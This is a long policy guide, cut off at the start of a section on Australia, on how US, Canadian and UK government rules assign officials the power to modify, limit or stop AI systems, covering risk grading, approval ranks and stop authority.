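# Designating accountable officials with authority to modify, limit or stop government AI systems

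## What the designation is and which rules apply

An accountable official is the named person in a government agency who must answer for the use and effects of an AI system. Designating one means recording the person's name and any powers they have to change the system, limit its use or stop it. For US intelligence agencies, the published starting point is the last question in the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020). It was published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which heads the Intelligence Community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the NSA. The question is about the person who receives complaints that a system no longer meets the framework and must then investigate and fix the problem. ODNI asks whether that person has "authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI".

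Modifying, limiting and stopping an AI system are three different powers. An official who can modify a system can retrain it, patch it or change its alert threshold. Limiting it means confining it to certain users, data or tasks. Stopping it may mean suspending it for an hour or retiring it for good. ODNI also attached these powers to the use of the AI, which matters when one model serves many offices. An official may be able to end a model's use in vetting job applicants but have no say over its work on satellite images.

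### A guide in the form of questions

According to Intelligence Community News' *IC releases AI framework*, the Intelligence Community released the framework and a set of principles on 23 July 2020, after the then director, John Ratcliffe, had approved both. The framework consists mostly of questions under ten headings, from a system's purpose to its stewardship. ODNI warns in the opening lines that the guide "is not a checklist" and that some of its concepts may not apply in every instance. The principles have no more legal force than the framework, since ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* sets out general norms and leaves existing laws, executive orders and policies unchanged. An agency that answered "no" to the stop question in 2020 would therefore not have broken the framework.

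The questions are more demanding than their status suggests. Under the heading on human judgment, ODNI asks who the accountable human should be, whether that person knows about the designation, what qualifications the role requires and how accountability passes to someone else. Under stewardship, it separately asks who will maintain and update the system, who is ultimately responsible for its decisions, who is accountable for its ethics at every stage, and who takes complaints. The question about stopping the system applies only to the person who takes complaints. The framework doesn't require that person to be the accountable human, so an agency could name a different person in answer to each question.

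### Four things that people confuse

Part of the trouble is the word "responsible". ODNI uses it in the framework for the person who keeps the system running and, in the very next question, for the person who must own its decisions. It helps to separate four things:

- Responsibility, in the working sense, is doing the job: maintaining the system, watching it, checking what comes out.
- Accountability is having to explain the results to a superior or an overseer and to take the consequences.
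- Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an official that the risk left after safeguards is tolerable.
- Stop authority is the recognised power to suspend or end the use of the system without first getting someone else's permission.

An invented case shows how finding a system's faults, answering for its results, accepting its risks and stopping it can fall to four different people. An intelligence agency uses a model to rank intercepted messages so that its few translators read the most promising ones first. One night the engineer who maintains the model notices that, since the last update, it has ranked nearly everything in one dialect at the bottom of the queue. Her job is to find such faults, but the agency's rules forbid her to change a live system without a change order. The head of the regional desk will have to explain any missed message to the agency's director, but he does not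 run the model, did not accept its risks and has to ask the operations centre to suspend it. Months earlier, a deputy director signed a record accepting that the model would sometimes misrank messages. Signing it gave her no power to suspend the model, and she has had nothing to do with it since. The duty officer in the operations centre can take any service offline without asking anybody. However, he does not read the language, will not be blamed for a missed message, and cannot tell whether a lack of promising messages means a faulty ranking or a quiet night. All four have done what the agency asked of them, but the model will keep running until somebody convinces the duty officer that there is a reason to stop it.

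Security approval adds to the confusion. Before an information system goes live, an authorising official accepts its security risk and permits it to operate. The US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has a guide, the *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, that adapts this process to its AI systems. The process assesses cybersecurity, so an official may judge that intruders will struggle to tamper with the ranking model without judging whether it ranks messages well. The file may then hold a signature for the model's security risk and none for its other risks.

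### The rules up to 2025

In the United States, the rules for a federal government AI system depend on whether it is part of a national security system, meaning a government information system used for intelligence, military or related purposes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, writes the rules for all other federal government AI. Some members of the public had raised national security systems with OMB by the time it issued its first full AI memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024. OMB (2024) replied that those systems also needed proper governance, but that the laws under which it was writing made it inappropriate to cover them.

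The White House filled this gap on 24 October 2024 with a presidential memorandum, NSM-25, and a companion document. In the memorandum, the White House (2024) observed that more general AI systems might take over many functions then performed by separate, purpose-built tools. That complicates any designation, because one model may then have a dozen mission owners, the officials responsible for the results it helps to achieve. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) addressed part of this difficulty by applying to the functions that rely on AI rather than to the whole information system around them. It covered AI used as a component of a national security system, new or existing, bought or built. Every federal use of AI was then to fall under either OMB's memorandum and its successors or the framework.

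Intelligence Community Directive 505 followed on 17 January 2025, over the signature of Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) binds the intelligence elements, the agencies and offices that make up the Community. It exempts some AI, such as vendors' products under evaluation before purchase, and exempts free public tools from most of its terms if the elements use them unmodified. Unlike the 2020 framework, it is written in terms of "shall", and several of its provisions touch on who answers for a system:

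- The head of each element must designate a chief AI officer in writing, and that officer oversees the element's AI through to its removal from use.
- Elements must set up processes for "identifying accountability for" unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased outputs, and for responding to them.
- Staff stay accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must be able to challenge, reject or replace what a system recommends.
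- An element may waive a minimum risk practice, but must normally report the waiver to the Community's chief AI officer within three days.

None of these provisions assigns each system a named person with authority to stop it. The process for identifying who is accountable for bad outputs could, as worded, start only after a bad output has occurred. The right to reject a recommendation applies to one output and doesn't stop the system from producing others. The directive uses the phrase "accountable official" once, for the Community's chief AI officer, who is accountable for implementing the directive itself.

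Directive 505 also changed the standing of the 2020 framework. It requires elements to apply safeguards for civil liberties and privacy. At a minimum, these must include adherence to the Community's guidance on AI ethics, and the directive gives the framework as an example of that guidance. Because the framework is a list of questions, it is not obvious what adhering to it involves. The most natural reading is that an element must consider the questions and be able to show its answers, including its answer on stop authority. The directive does not require that answer to be yes.

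In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Agencies must follow its requirements, which include extra safeguards for high-impact AI, broadly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. M-25-21 kept the earlier memo's national security exclusion. The exclusion is broader for the inventories of AI uses that agencies must compile. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems and any AI used within the Intelligence Community. The inventories therefore omit even the AI in an intelligence agency's routine office software, and outsiders cannot use them to find out which AI systems such an agency runs.

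### NSPM-11 and its accountability clause

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It applies to the "national security enterprise", which covers the Pentagon, the Intelligence Community and any other agency that develops, deploys or uses national security systems or otherwise has a national security role. It rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

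Accountability is one of the memorandum's four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation and assurance. The accountability clause first bars the agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It also requires their use of AI to respect the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. It keeps commanders, directors and agency heads at every level "responsible and accountable" for ensuring that their people meet "these obligations". Their accountability must also keep pace with AI's capabilities and with the rules on privacy and civil liberties.

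"These obligations" are the ones about speech, bias, surveillance and rights. The assurance pillar covers whether a system does its job properly, and it places that duty on the enterprise as a whole rather than on any particular official. In the invented case, the head of the regional desk has probably not breached the accountability clause, since a model that lawfully misranks messages violates nobody's rights. He would still answer to his managers in the ordinary way, as he would have without the memorandum.

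Two of the memorandum's definitions bear directly on a designation. The chain of command is a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority and control for a lawful purpose, but the definition does not specify which of them may halt which system. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". The memorandum requires agencies to adopt controllable systems, but the definition does not identify who takes the corrective action, which could be anything from adjusting a setting to a full shutdown. The memorandum also requires that no vendor be able to disable a system without the government's approval, but this requirement does not specify who within the agency may halt one.

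The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads responsible but does not require a named person for each system. An agency head could be answerable for four hundred systems and comply without designating anyone for any of them.

Commentators have mostly argued about the memorandum's overall stance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, calls the memorandum's language on constitutional rights lip service. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate, more favorable readings by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon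 official. Nguyen takes the standard to mean a system that is "severable the moment it goes wrong". That would be a real stop requirement, but the word "severable" does not appear in the memorandum. Horowitz finds more continuity than change and thinks it right to keep humans accountable through the chain of command, provided that officials take the language seriously. He says he is unsure whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. If it does not, the courts offer little help, because the memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government.

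### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule | Issuer and date | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Framework | ODNI, June 2020 | Nobody by itself; intelligence elements through Directive 505 | Current, under a new title |
| NSM-25 and companion framework | White House, October 2024 | Agencies using AI in national security systems | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
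| Directive 505 | ODNI, January 2025 | Intelligence elements | Apparently in force; no public replacement |
| M-25-21 | OMB, April 2025 | Federal agencies, outside national security systems | In force |
| NSPM-11 | White House, June 2026 | Pentagon, intelligence elements, other national security agencies | In force; governance policy not public |

NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB until 3 September 2026, 90 days, to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy was to be as consistent as appropriate with civilian rules such as M-25-21. No version appears to have become public by 6 December, though one may exist, since the memorandum does not mention publication. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported that the president had re-established the committee in June. In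 2024, every federal use of AI fell under one of two documents, and one of those no longer applies. For a military system outside the Intelligence Community, the only public rules now are NSPM-11's general clauses and whatever rules the department has made for itself.

ODNI has amended Directive 505 once, only to reflect executive orders that President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. The amended text still requires impact assessments and minimum risk practices drawn from NSM-25 and its companion framework. No later amendment or replacement has been found, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because ODNI has archived the website that hosts the public copy and no longer updates it.

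Directive 505 probably remains in effect despite the rescission of NSM-25. Haines issued it under the National Security Act, an intelligence authorisation statute and a standing executive order on intelligence, none of which depends on NSM-25. NSPM-11 also requires agency heads to update their existing policies once the new guidance is out, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed. The status of the practices that the directive borrowed is less clear. If the Community's chief AI officer has already copied them into the risk framework that the directive calls for, they arguably survive as ODNI's own guidance. If not, the directive refers to a document that no longer has any force.

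The Community's website does not settle the matter. On 21 November 2026, more than five months after the rescission, its list of AI documents still included the companion framework to NSM-25. ODNI's 2020 guide was listed under the title *Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. The new titles follow a September order in which President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Directive 505 and NSPM-11 take their definition of AI from the same federal statute, so a new title alone does not change what they cover.

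The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, would make any fix to the directive. He also took charge of the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Agencies do not have to wait for him to fix it. NSPM-11 preserves agency heads' legal authority, and nothing in it or in Directive 505 prevents them from naming a person for each system with the power to stop it. Designations based only on NSM-25 or its companion framework need a new basis.

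## Grading the risk of a use and setting the degree of human control

Under ODNI's 2020 framework, the assessed risk of an AI use should determine "at which point in the process and to what degree" a human takes part. Uses in intelligence work range from basic business tasks to highly sensitive analysis. A person might take part before an analyst relies on an output, or before the output goes to another office for a further use. Their involvement could range from checking a sample each month to making every decision, with the AI's output as one piece of evidence among several.

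The framework has no scale for assessing risk, so two offices could both follow it and still grade the same tool differently. An agency that wants consistent grades has to borrow a scale or build one. Civilian rules offer two examples. OMB's M-25-21 separates high-impact AI from everything else, while Canada sorts systems into four levels.

The grade also affects what the accountable official must be able to do. A person who makes each final decision can catch bad outputs one at a time. If nobody reviews the outputs, the only human control left is to change, limit or stop the system, so even a low-risk system needs someone who can do that. For example, if a permit system wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty, the harm is small each day but adds up to a good deal over a year.

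### Why the grade belongs to the use

A single risk grade for an AI model can be wrong for some of its uses. If an agency uses one translation model both to read foreign newspapers and to translate asylum seekers' statements, an error in an article may waste an analyst's time, but an error in a statement may send someone back to the country they fled. OMB attaches its safeguards to "use cases" and counts a significant change of context, scope or purpose as a significant modification, which calls for a new assessment even if the software is unchanged.

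Grading each use separately can miss a risk that many uses share. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to make AI technologies available across the national security enterprise, for several missions where possible. One model could then support forty uses that each pose a modest risk, and a faulty update could damage all forty at once, which none of their grades would reflect. The agency therefore also needs someone who is accountable for the shared model and can withdraw it from every use.

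### The high-impact test in M-25-21

OMB's full test has two parts. The agency must use the AI's output as a principal basis for what it decides or does, and the effect on at least one of the following must be legal, material, binding or significant:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
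- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself lower a use's risk grade, because a use can be high-impact under OMB's rules with or without human oversight. A reviewer can affect the grade indirectly, since an AI score may no longer be a principal basis for a decision if an officer weighs it against a full file and an interview. But OMB does not define "principal", and an officer who agrees with the score in 98 of 100 cases may be giving little weight to anything else.

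OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use. Several matter to security agencies: risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, biometric identification in public places, control of access to government buildings, and attack or active defence that could seriously injure people. The list also includes decisions about hiring, promoting and dismissing federal staff.

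An "appropriate agency official" may rebut the presumption by notifying the chief AI officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. OMB does not specify the official's rank or bar the manager who wants the tool from making this determination. The chief AI officer does not have to approve the determination but may overrule it at any time and treat the use as high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as the law and government policy allow.

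OMB introduces the fifteen categories as uses in which AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An official who thinks an output is only background could therefore conclude that the use is not on the list and that there is no presumption to rebut in writing. OMB probably did not intend this, since it recognises in a footnote that AI can play a part in a listed category without meeting the definition. An agency can prevent this reading by requiring a written determination whenever AI plays any part in a listed category.

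A high-impact use must meet seven minimum practices. The agency must:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights
- monitor the AI for faults, harm and changes in how people use it
- train its operators on the specific system
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm
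- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

OMB does not assume that more human involvement is always safer. It gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, so waiting for a person's approval would defeat its purpose. The agency must still determine who oversees such a mechanism and who is accountable for it.

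The impact assessment records the acceptance of risk. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the AI must review it, and the person accepting the risk must see that reviewer's comments and sign. OMB does not give the person who signs power to stop the system, so the deputy director in the message-ranking case could have been just as powerless under M-25-21.

### Discontinuing, piloting and waiving

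Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met the minimum practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. OMB also requires agencies to plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, and to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate. OMB assigns these duties to the agency without naming the official who carries them out, so unless the agency designates one, it may have to stop a use when no official has the authority to do so.

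A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if its scale and duration are limited, the chief AI officer has certified it and the agency tracks the certification centrally. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let the people who interact with the AI opt in or out. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so a year-long trial on every visa applicant at one consulate could arguably qualify. Designating an accountable official is especially useful for pilots, because they may lack the testing and monitoring that would reveal a fault.

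If a use beyond the pilot stage does not meet a requirement, the agency must discontinue it or obtain a waiver. Only the chief AI officer may grant a waiver, and the officer may not delegate that power. The officer must first assess the specific system in its context, then determine in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary where the law permits and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The accountable official should receive a copy, because each waived safeguard removes a chance to notice that something has gone wrong.

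Intelligence elements do not have to follow these practices, even for AI outside national security systems, though OMB encourages them to. Pentagon offices that are not intelligence elements must follow them for uses such as a hiring tool on an ordinary office network, but not for AI used as a component of a national security system. An intelligence element can adopt the practices through its own rules, but since June 2026 it has had fewer public lists to draw on.

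### The categories of the 2024 framework

Until NSPM-11 rescinded it, the White House's companion framework to NSM-25 prohibited national security agencies from using AI for nine purposes and identified other uses they had to treat as high-impact. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final determination of someone's immigration status. They also could not issue intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs without warning the reader, or remove the human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

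Seven activities were presumed to be high impact. They included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. The presumption applied if AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome, a test that is easier to meet than OMB's "principal basis" test. For example, a score that an analyst weighed with other evidence could significantly influence a nomination to a watch list without being a principal basis for it.

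The safeguards largely resembled OMB's, but the framework also required processes for senior leaders to approve uses that posed significant risks. Waivers lasted a year at most, though a chief AI officer could renew them. The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments were to publish the number of waivers every year.

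The rescission removed these categories as a common public rule. Some of the prohibited conduct was already unlawful, and NSPM-11 itself bars censorship and unlawful surveillance. But it has no counterpart to the ban on AI making final immigration determinations or to the warning on reports based solely on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the rescission by arguing that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". EPIC objects that NSPM-11 offers no comparable framework for protecting rights. That is correct for the public text, but NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, which may contain its own categories, and Directive 505 may have preserved some of the old ones inside the Intelligence Community. Agencies can still use the 2024 lists when they grade their own systems.

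### Canada's four levels

Canada grades a narrower set of systems in much finer detail. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make, or help officials to make, administrative decisions, meaning those that affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before such a system goes live, the department must complete a questionnaire, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation. The score determines the system's level. The last two columns of the table come from the directive's 2023 text.

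| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human | Deputy head, the department's top official |
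| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. One aim was to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2023 text makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or "any other person" whom the deputy head names, responsible for meeting the requirements. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), a draft of the amendments, replaced "any other person" with "senior official". Agencies outside Canada that want to copy the approvals should check them against the amended directive.

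Mitigation can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If it earns at least 62 of the 77 points available for mitigation, the tool deducts 15% of the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text, it would then need neither the deputy head's approval nor a human to make the final decision. Rewarding departments for good safeguards is reasonable, but consulting experts and keeping audit trails do not make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

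The weighting is also odd for a scale of harm. Questions about a system's impact are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about its data. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and type of decision, but nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36% of those available, and would be at Level II. An intelligence agency that borrows the tool should add a rule that puts any use with sufficiently grave consequences in the top levels, whatever its total score.

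The Canadian rules in the table do not cover all security systems. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, the directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. It also excludes national security systems, although departments that use them for administrative decisions should comply as far as they can without harming national security. Canada is stricter than the United States on pilots, because the directive covers even a small trial if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. It exempts only research and testing that affect no such decisions.

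### Three uses graded

The three uses below are hypothetical. The Canadian grades are estimates based on the level descriptions, since a real score would depend on 65 answers.

| Use | US test | Canadian level | Suggested human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tool that translates foreign news | Not high-impact | Out of scope | Users check passages that matter; a manager reviews samples |
| Tool that ranks visa applicants for interview | Presumed high-impact | II or III | An officer can interview anyone, whatever the ranking |
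| Tool that nominates people for a watch list | High-impact by definition, but probably exempt | III or IV by effect, but probably excluded | An analyst checks the evidence before each nomination takes effect |

The translation tool should be graded low-risk only while people use it for news. OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when the responses are legally binding or when the translation is used in an interaction that directly informs an agency decision. If a case officer uses the tool to translate an applicant's letter before deciding a claim, the tool needs the full set of safeguards. The designation should therefore state which material the tool may translate, and the accountable official should be able to block the rest.

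If applicants near the bottom of the visa tool's ranking never get an interview, the ranking is a principal basis for refusing them one. The agency might still argue that an officer decides who gets a visa and the ranking only helps, but that argument is stronger if everyone gets an interview within the same week and the tool only sets the order. In Canada the tool is in scope either way, because the Government of Canada includes triage by machine-defined criteria. A short delay suggests Level II, while refusal without an interview is harder to undo and suggests Level III, which under the 2023 text would require the deputy head's approval and a human final decision.

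A wrong nomination to a watch list can do the most damage of the three. It may get a person detained or barred from flying, and someone who never learns of the listing cannot correct it. That is a reason to choose Level IV, even though an agency can in principle remove a name. Under OMB's definition, the tool is clearly high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the nomination. But such a tool would probably belong to an intelligence element or form part of a national security system, so M-25-21's practices would not bind its users. The 2024 framework presumed that this use was high-impact. Since the rescission, this use has had the weakest public rules of the three, and the agency running it has to set the grade and the safeguards largely by itself.

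### Whether risk should set the official's rank

Canada's table suggests that the more harm a use could do, the more senior the person who answers for it should be. The main argument for this rule is legitimacy: a decision to expose the public to a grave risk should come from someone whom ministers or legislators can question and remove. A senior official can also weigh the risk against the agency's other work and refuse a powerful office that wants the tool, both of which a section chief may have trouble doing.

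OMB, by contrast, tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials at the "lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the mission outcome. Its stated aim is to act quickly with sufficient guardrails. Because the level must be "appropriate", an agency can still refer its most serious risks to more senior officials.

Giving this authority to a senior official has two drawbacks that matter most once a system is running. A deputy head may be slow to act because they are travelling or need a briefing before deciding anything. They may also know too little about the system's daily work. A deputy head who approved the visa tool in March is unlikely to notice in October that it has begun ranking applicants from one province lower, while the officer who reads their files might notice within days. No published study appears to have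 compared how systems fare under senior and junior officials, so the arguments for each rest on reasoning rather than results.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the agency separates approving a use from stopping it. Approval comes before deployment, when a senior official usually has time to study the assessment and take responsibility for it. Stopping may have to happen in minutes. Pausing the visa tool by mistake slows work for a day, whereas stopping it too late could mean people lose their interviews. Risk should therefore determine the rank of the officials who approve a use and allow it to restart, while someone close enough to see the problem should have the authority to stop it. Canada's 2023 text partly separates the two. It requires more senior approval for high-level systems and leaves the continuing duties with the programme's assistant deputy minister, but it does not specify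 who may suspend a running system.

This arrangement works less well when stopping the system is dangerous. If border officers rely on an AI tool to check travellers against a watch list, switching it off may let a dangerous person through or strand thousands of people. The agency should then grade the risk of stopping the tool as well as the risk of using it, and prepare a fallback that the official with authority to stop it can order without waiting for a superior. Limiting the tool may be safer than stopping it, for example by having a person review its matches while the ordinary name check continues.

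### The incentive to grade low

A low risk grade saves an office work. Under M-25-21, the office avoids the impact assessment, the independent review and the appeals process. Canada's 2023 text lets a system make the final decision at Level II, but at Level III the office must pay people to make every final decision. The office that wants the tool often knows most about it, so it tends to supply the facts for the grade and may choose the grade as well.

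Parts of both systems make the problem worse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has never examined its training data could therefore score lower than one that has examined its data and found a problem. In the United States, the chief AI officer may overrule a low grade but must also promote AI adoption. OMB makes the same officer responsible for certifying pilots and granting waivers.

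Publication is the main outside check on risk grades. Canadian departments must publish their final assessments, and US agencies covered by M-25-21 must publish summaries of their determinations and waivers. A journalist or an applicant's lawyer can then challenge a grade that looks too low. No published study appears to have measured how often agencies grade too low. Grading every use high would leave reviewers little time for the uses that need close review.

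Intelligence agencies usually cannot publish their risk grades, so they need an internal check instead. Someone outside the office that wants the tool should confirm the grade, and that person should have access to the system and the power to raise the grade. If the answer to a grading question is unknown, the grader should assume the highest risk until it is known. The grader should also record what would change the grade, such as the tool affecting a new group of people or the agency removing a human check. The accountable official then knows when to ask for a new grade and can limit the use until it arrives.

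## Choosing who holds the authority

A risk grade helps an agency decide how senior the official approving a use should be, but several officials may still have a claim to the power to stop it. Six candidates recur in the published rules: the operator who runs the system, the mission owner who is responsible for the result, the chief AI officer, the authorising official who accepts the security risk, the privacy and civil liberties officer, and the head of the agency. The table's entries are judgements about a typical holder of each post, since no agency appears to publish how long its officials take to stop a system.

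| Candidate | Knows most about | Could act within | Loses by stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Today's outputs on their own cases | Minutes | Time, and perhaps a supervisor's goodwill |
| Mission owner | What a wrong or missing output costs | Minutes to hours | Results on which superiors judge the office |
| Chief AI officer | AI rules, vendors and other uses of the same model | Hours to days | Progress on adoption, which is part of the job |
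| Authorising official | Intrusion, tampering and weak points in the network | Hours to days | Little, apart from complaints by users |
| Privacy and civil liberties officer | The law, and harm to people outside the agency | Days, since news often arrives as a complaint | Little, apart from the mission office's cooperation |
| Agency head | The agency's priorities and political risks | Days, without a prior briefing | Public embarrassment, and results across the agency |

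### What American rules let each candidate do

An operator in an intelligence element can reject an output but has to report the problem to get any wider action taken. ODNI's Directive 505 requires elements to tell users how to raise concerns and to accept anonymous complaints when appropriate. Operators also tend to see only their own cases, and a visa officer with thirty files cannot easily tell a faulty model from a run of unusual applications.

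In footnotes to its "lowest appropriate level" rule, OMB encourages agencies to choose the mission owner but doesn't require it, so an agency may give the job to its technology office instead. The rule lets the chosen official assess, mitigate and accept risk. Of these powers, mitigation is the closest to stop authority, because ending a use is sometimes the only way to reduce its risk. An agency that relies on this reading should put it in writing, since a vendor or a network office may read the rule differently.

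The memorandum exempts intelligence elements from its safeguards for high-impact AI, but not from this rule. The rule therefore appears to apply to their AI outside national security systems, such as a payroll tool on an unclassified network.

Chief AI officers have broad responsibilities but little direct power over a running system. In a large civilian agency, the officer must be a senior executive with significant AI expertise, and serves under the deputy secretary as vice-chair of the agency's AI governance board. OMB lets the officer revoke a safeguard waiver at any time, and the agency must then either apply the missing safeguard or discontinue the use. Revocation can therefore amount to a stop order, but only for the few uses that have a waiver.

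In the Intelligence Community, each element's chief AI officer must oversee AI through to its removal from use. That could mean ordering the removal, or only checking that someone else carried it out properly. ODNI gives the head of the element the same duty in almost the same words, and neither official has an express power to halt a system. The chief AI officer has more influence before a system goes live, because elements must consult that officer during security approval when compliance with the directive requires it.

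An official who stops an AI system in an intelligence element may also have to consider other agencies. Elements must notify the Intelligence Community's chief AI officer at least 30 days before an expected change to their AI that could seriously disrupt another element's work, or as soon as practicable if the change is unexpected. An emergency stop presumably counts as unexpected, so the rule need not delay it, but a planned retirement that could cause such disruption requires the full 30 days' notice.

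The authorising official has the clearest existing power to stop a system. Under the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, that official can refuse permission to operate or halt a running system whose risk has become unacceptable. Network staff already know how to carry out such an order. OMB notes that accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from this process and does not replace it. The permission also covers a whole information system, and the AI may be only a small part of it. Withdrawing permission to stop a faulty ranking function could also take down the case files, the search tool and the staff directory. That may be justified if intruders are tampering with the model. But an official who did it because the model handles one dialect badly would be using a security power for another purpose, and the mission office would have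 good grounds to object.

Privacy and civil liberties officers can advise and report. ODNI's officer helps write the Intelligence Community's AI guidance, has access to the elements' waivers, and reports to the Director of National Intelligence at least once a year. Each element must consult its own privacy official when it develops safeguards. These duties do not include the power to suspend a system, and annual reporting is a slow way to deal with a model that is already harming people.

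An agency head can normally order any of the agency's systems shut off, within the law, but it is hard to know when to do so. ODNI lists 21 duties for the head of each intelligence element, including testing AI for shifts in performance, auditing it and registering every model. Nobody could carry these out personally for dozens of systems. In practice, the head helps most by giving someone else the power to shut systems off and backing that person when another office complains.

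### Britain's senior officers and project owners

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, deliberately spreads responsibility for how an AI system behaves, so that neither the operator nor the official who holds the formal duty for safety is solely responsible. The ministry's governance chain must identify a responsible person for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Who is ultimately responsible and accountable for using the system must also be set out for every agreed context, and the ministry must check these responsibilities again if the context changes.

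Riskier uses need approval from more senior people. The most serious cases go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional circumstances to ministers. The command or organisation concerned decides on moderate and minor ones, and may delegate those decisions further.

The British rule on stopping a system is firmer than the American ones. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". The ministry does not say who must do this, so a project team could agree that a system has to stop and still disagree about whose job it is to stop it.

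Each major UK defence organisation must appoint a responsible AI senior officer, and 17 had done so by October 2025, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", although these officers would be obvious candidates for the authority to modify, limit or stop AI systems. They set up governance, training and routes for raising problems, and submit annual statements of assurance, but do not certify systems or run their deployment. Most risks stay at the local level, and senior responsible owners, the officials who answer for individual projects, pass the more significant ones upwards.

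The senior responsible owner is therefore closer to being Britain's accountable official for a given system than the officer with "responsible AI" in the title. The ministry also reports early success with more junior responsible AI officers inside units, who report incidents, reduce risks and have a clear route to the senior officer. However, the ministry is assessing its own scheme and gives no figures. These junior officers are well placed to notice faults, so an organisation that appoints them could reasonably let them pause a system too.

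JSP 936 applies across the Ministry of Defence, with exceptions such as public search engines and low-risk office tools. It does not bind MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, which are not part of the ministry. The ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026, but no version later than 1.1 appears to be public.

### Australia's officials and use-case owners

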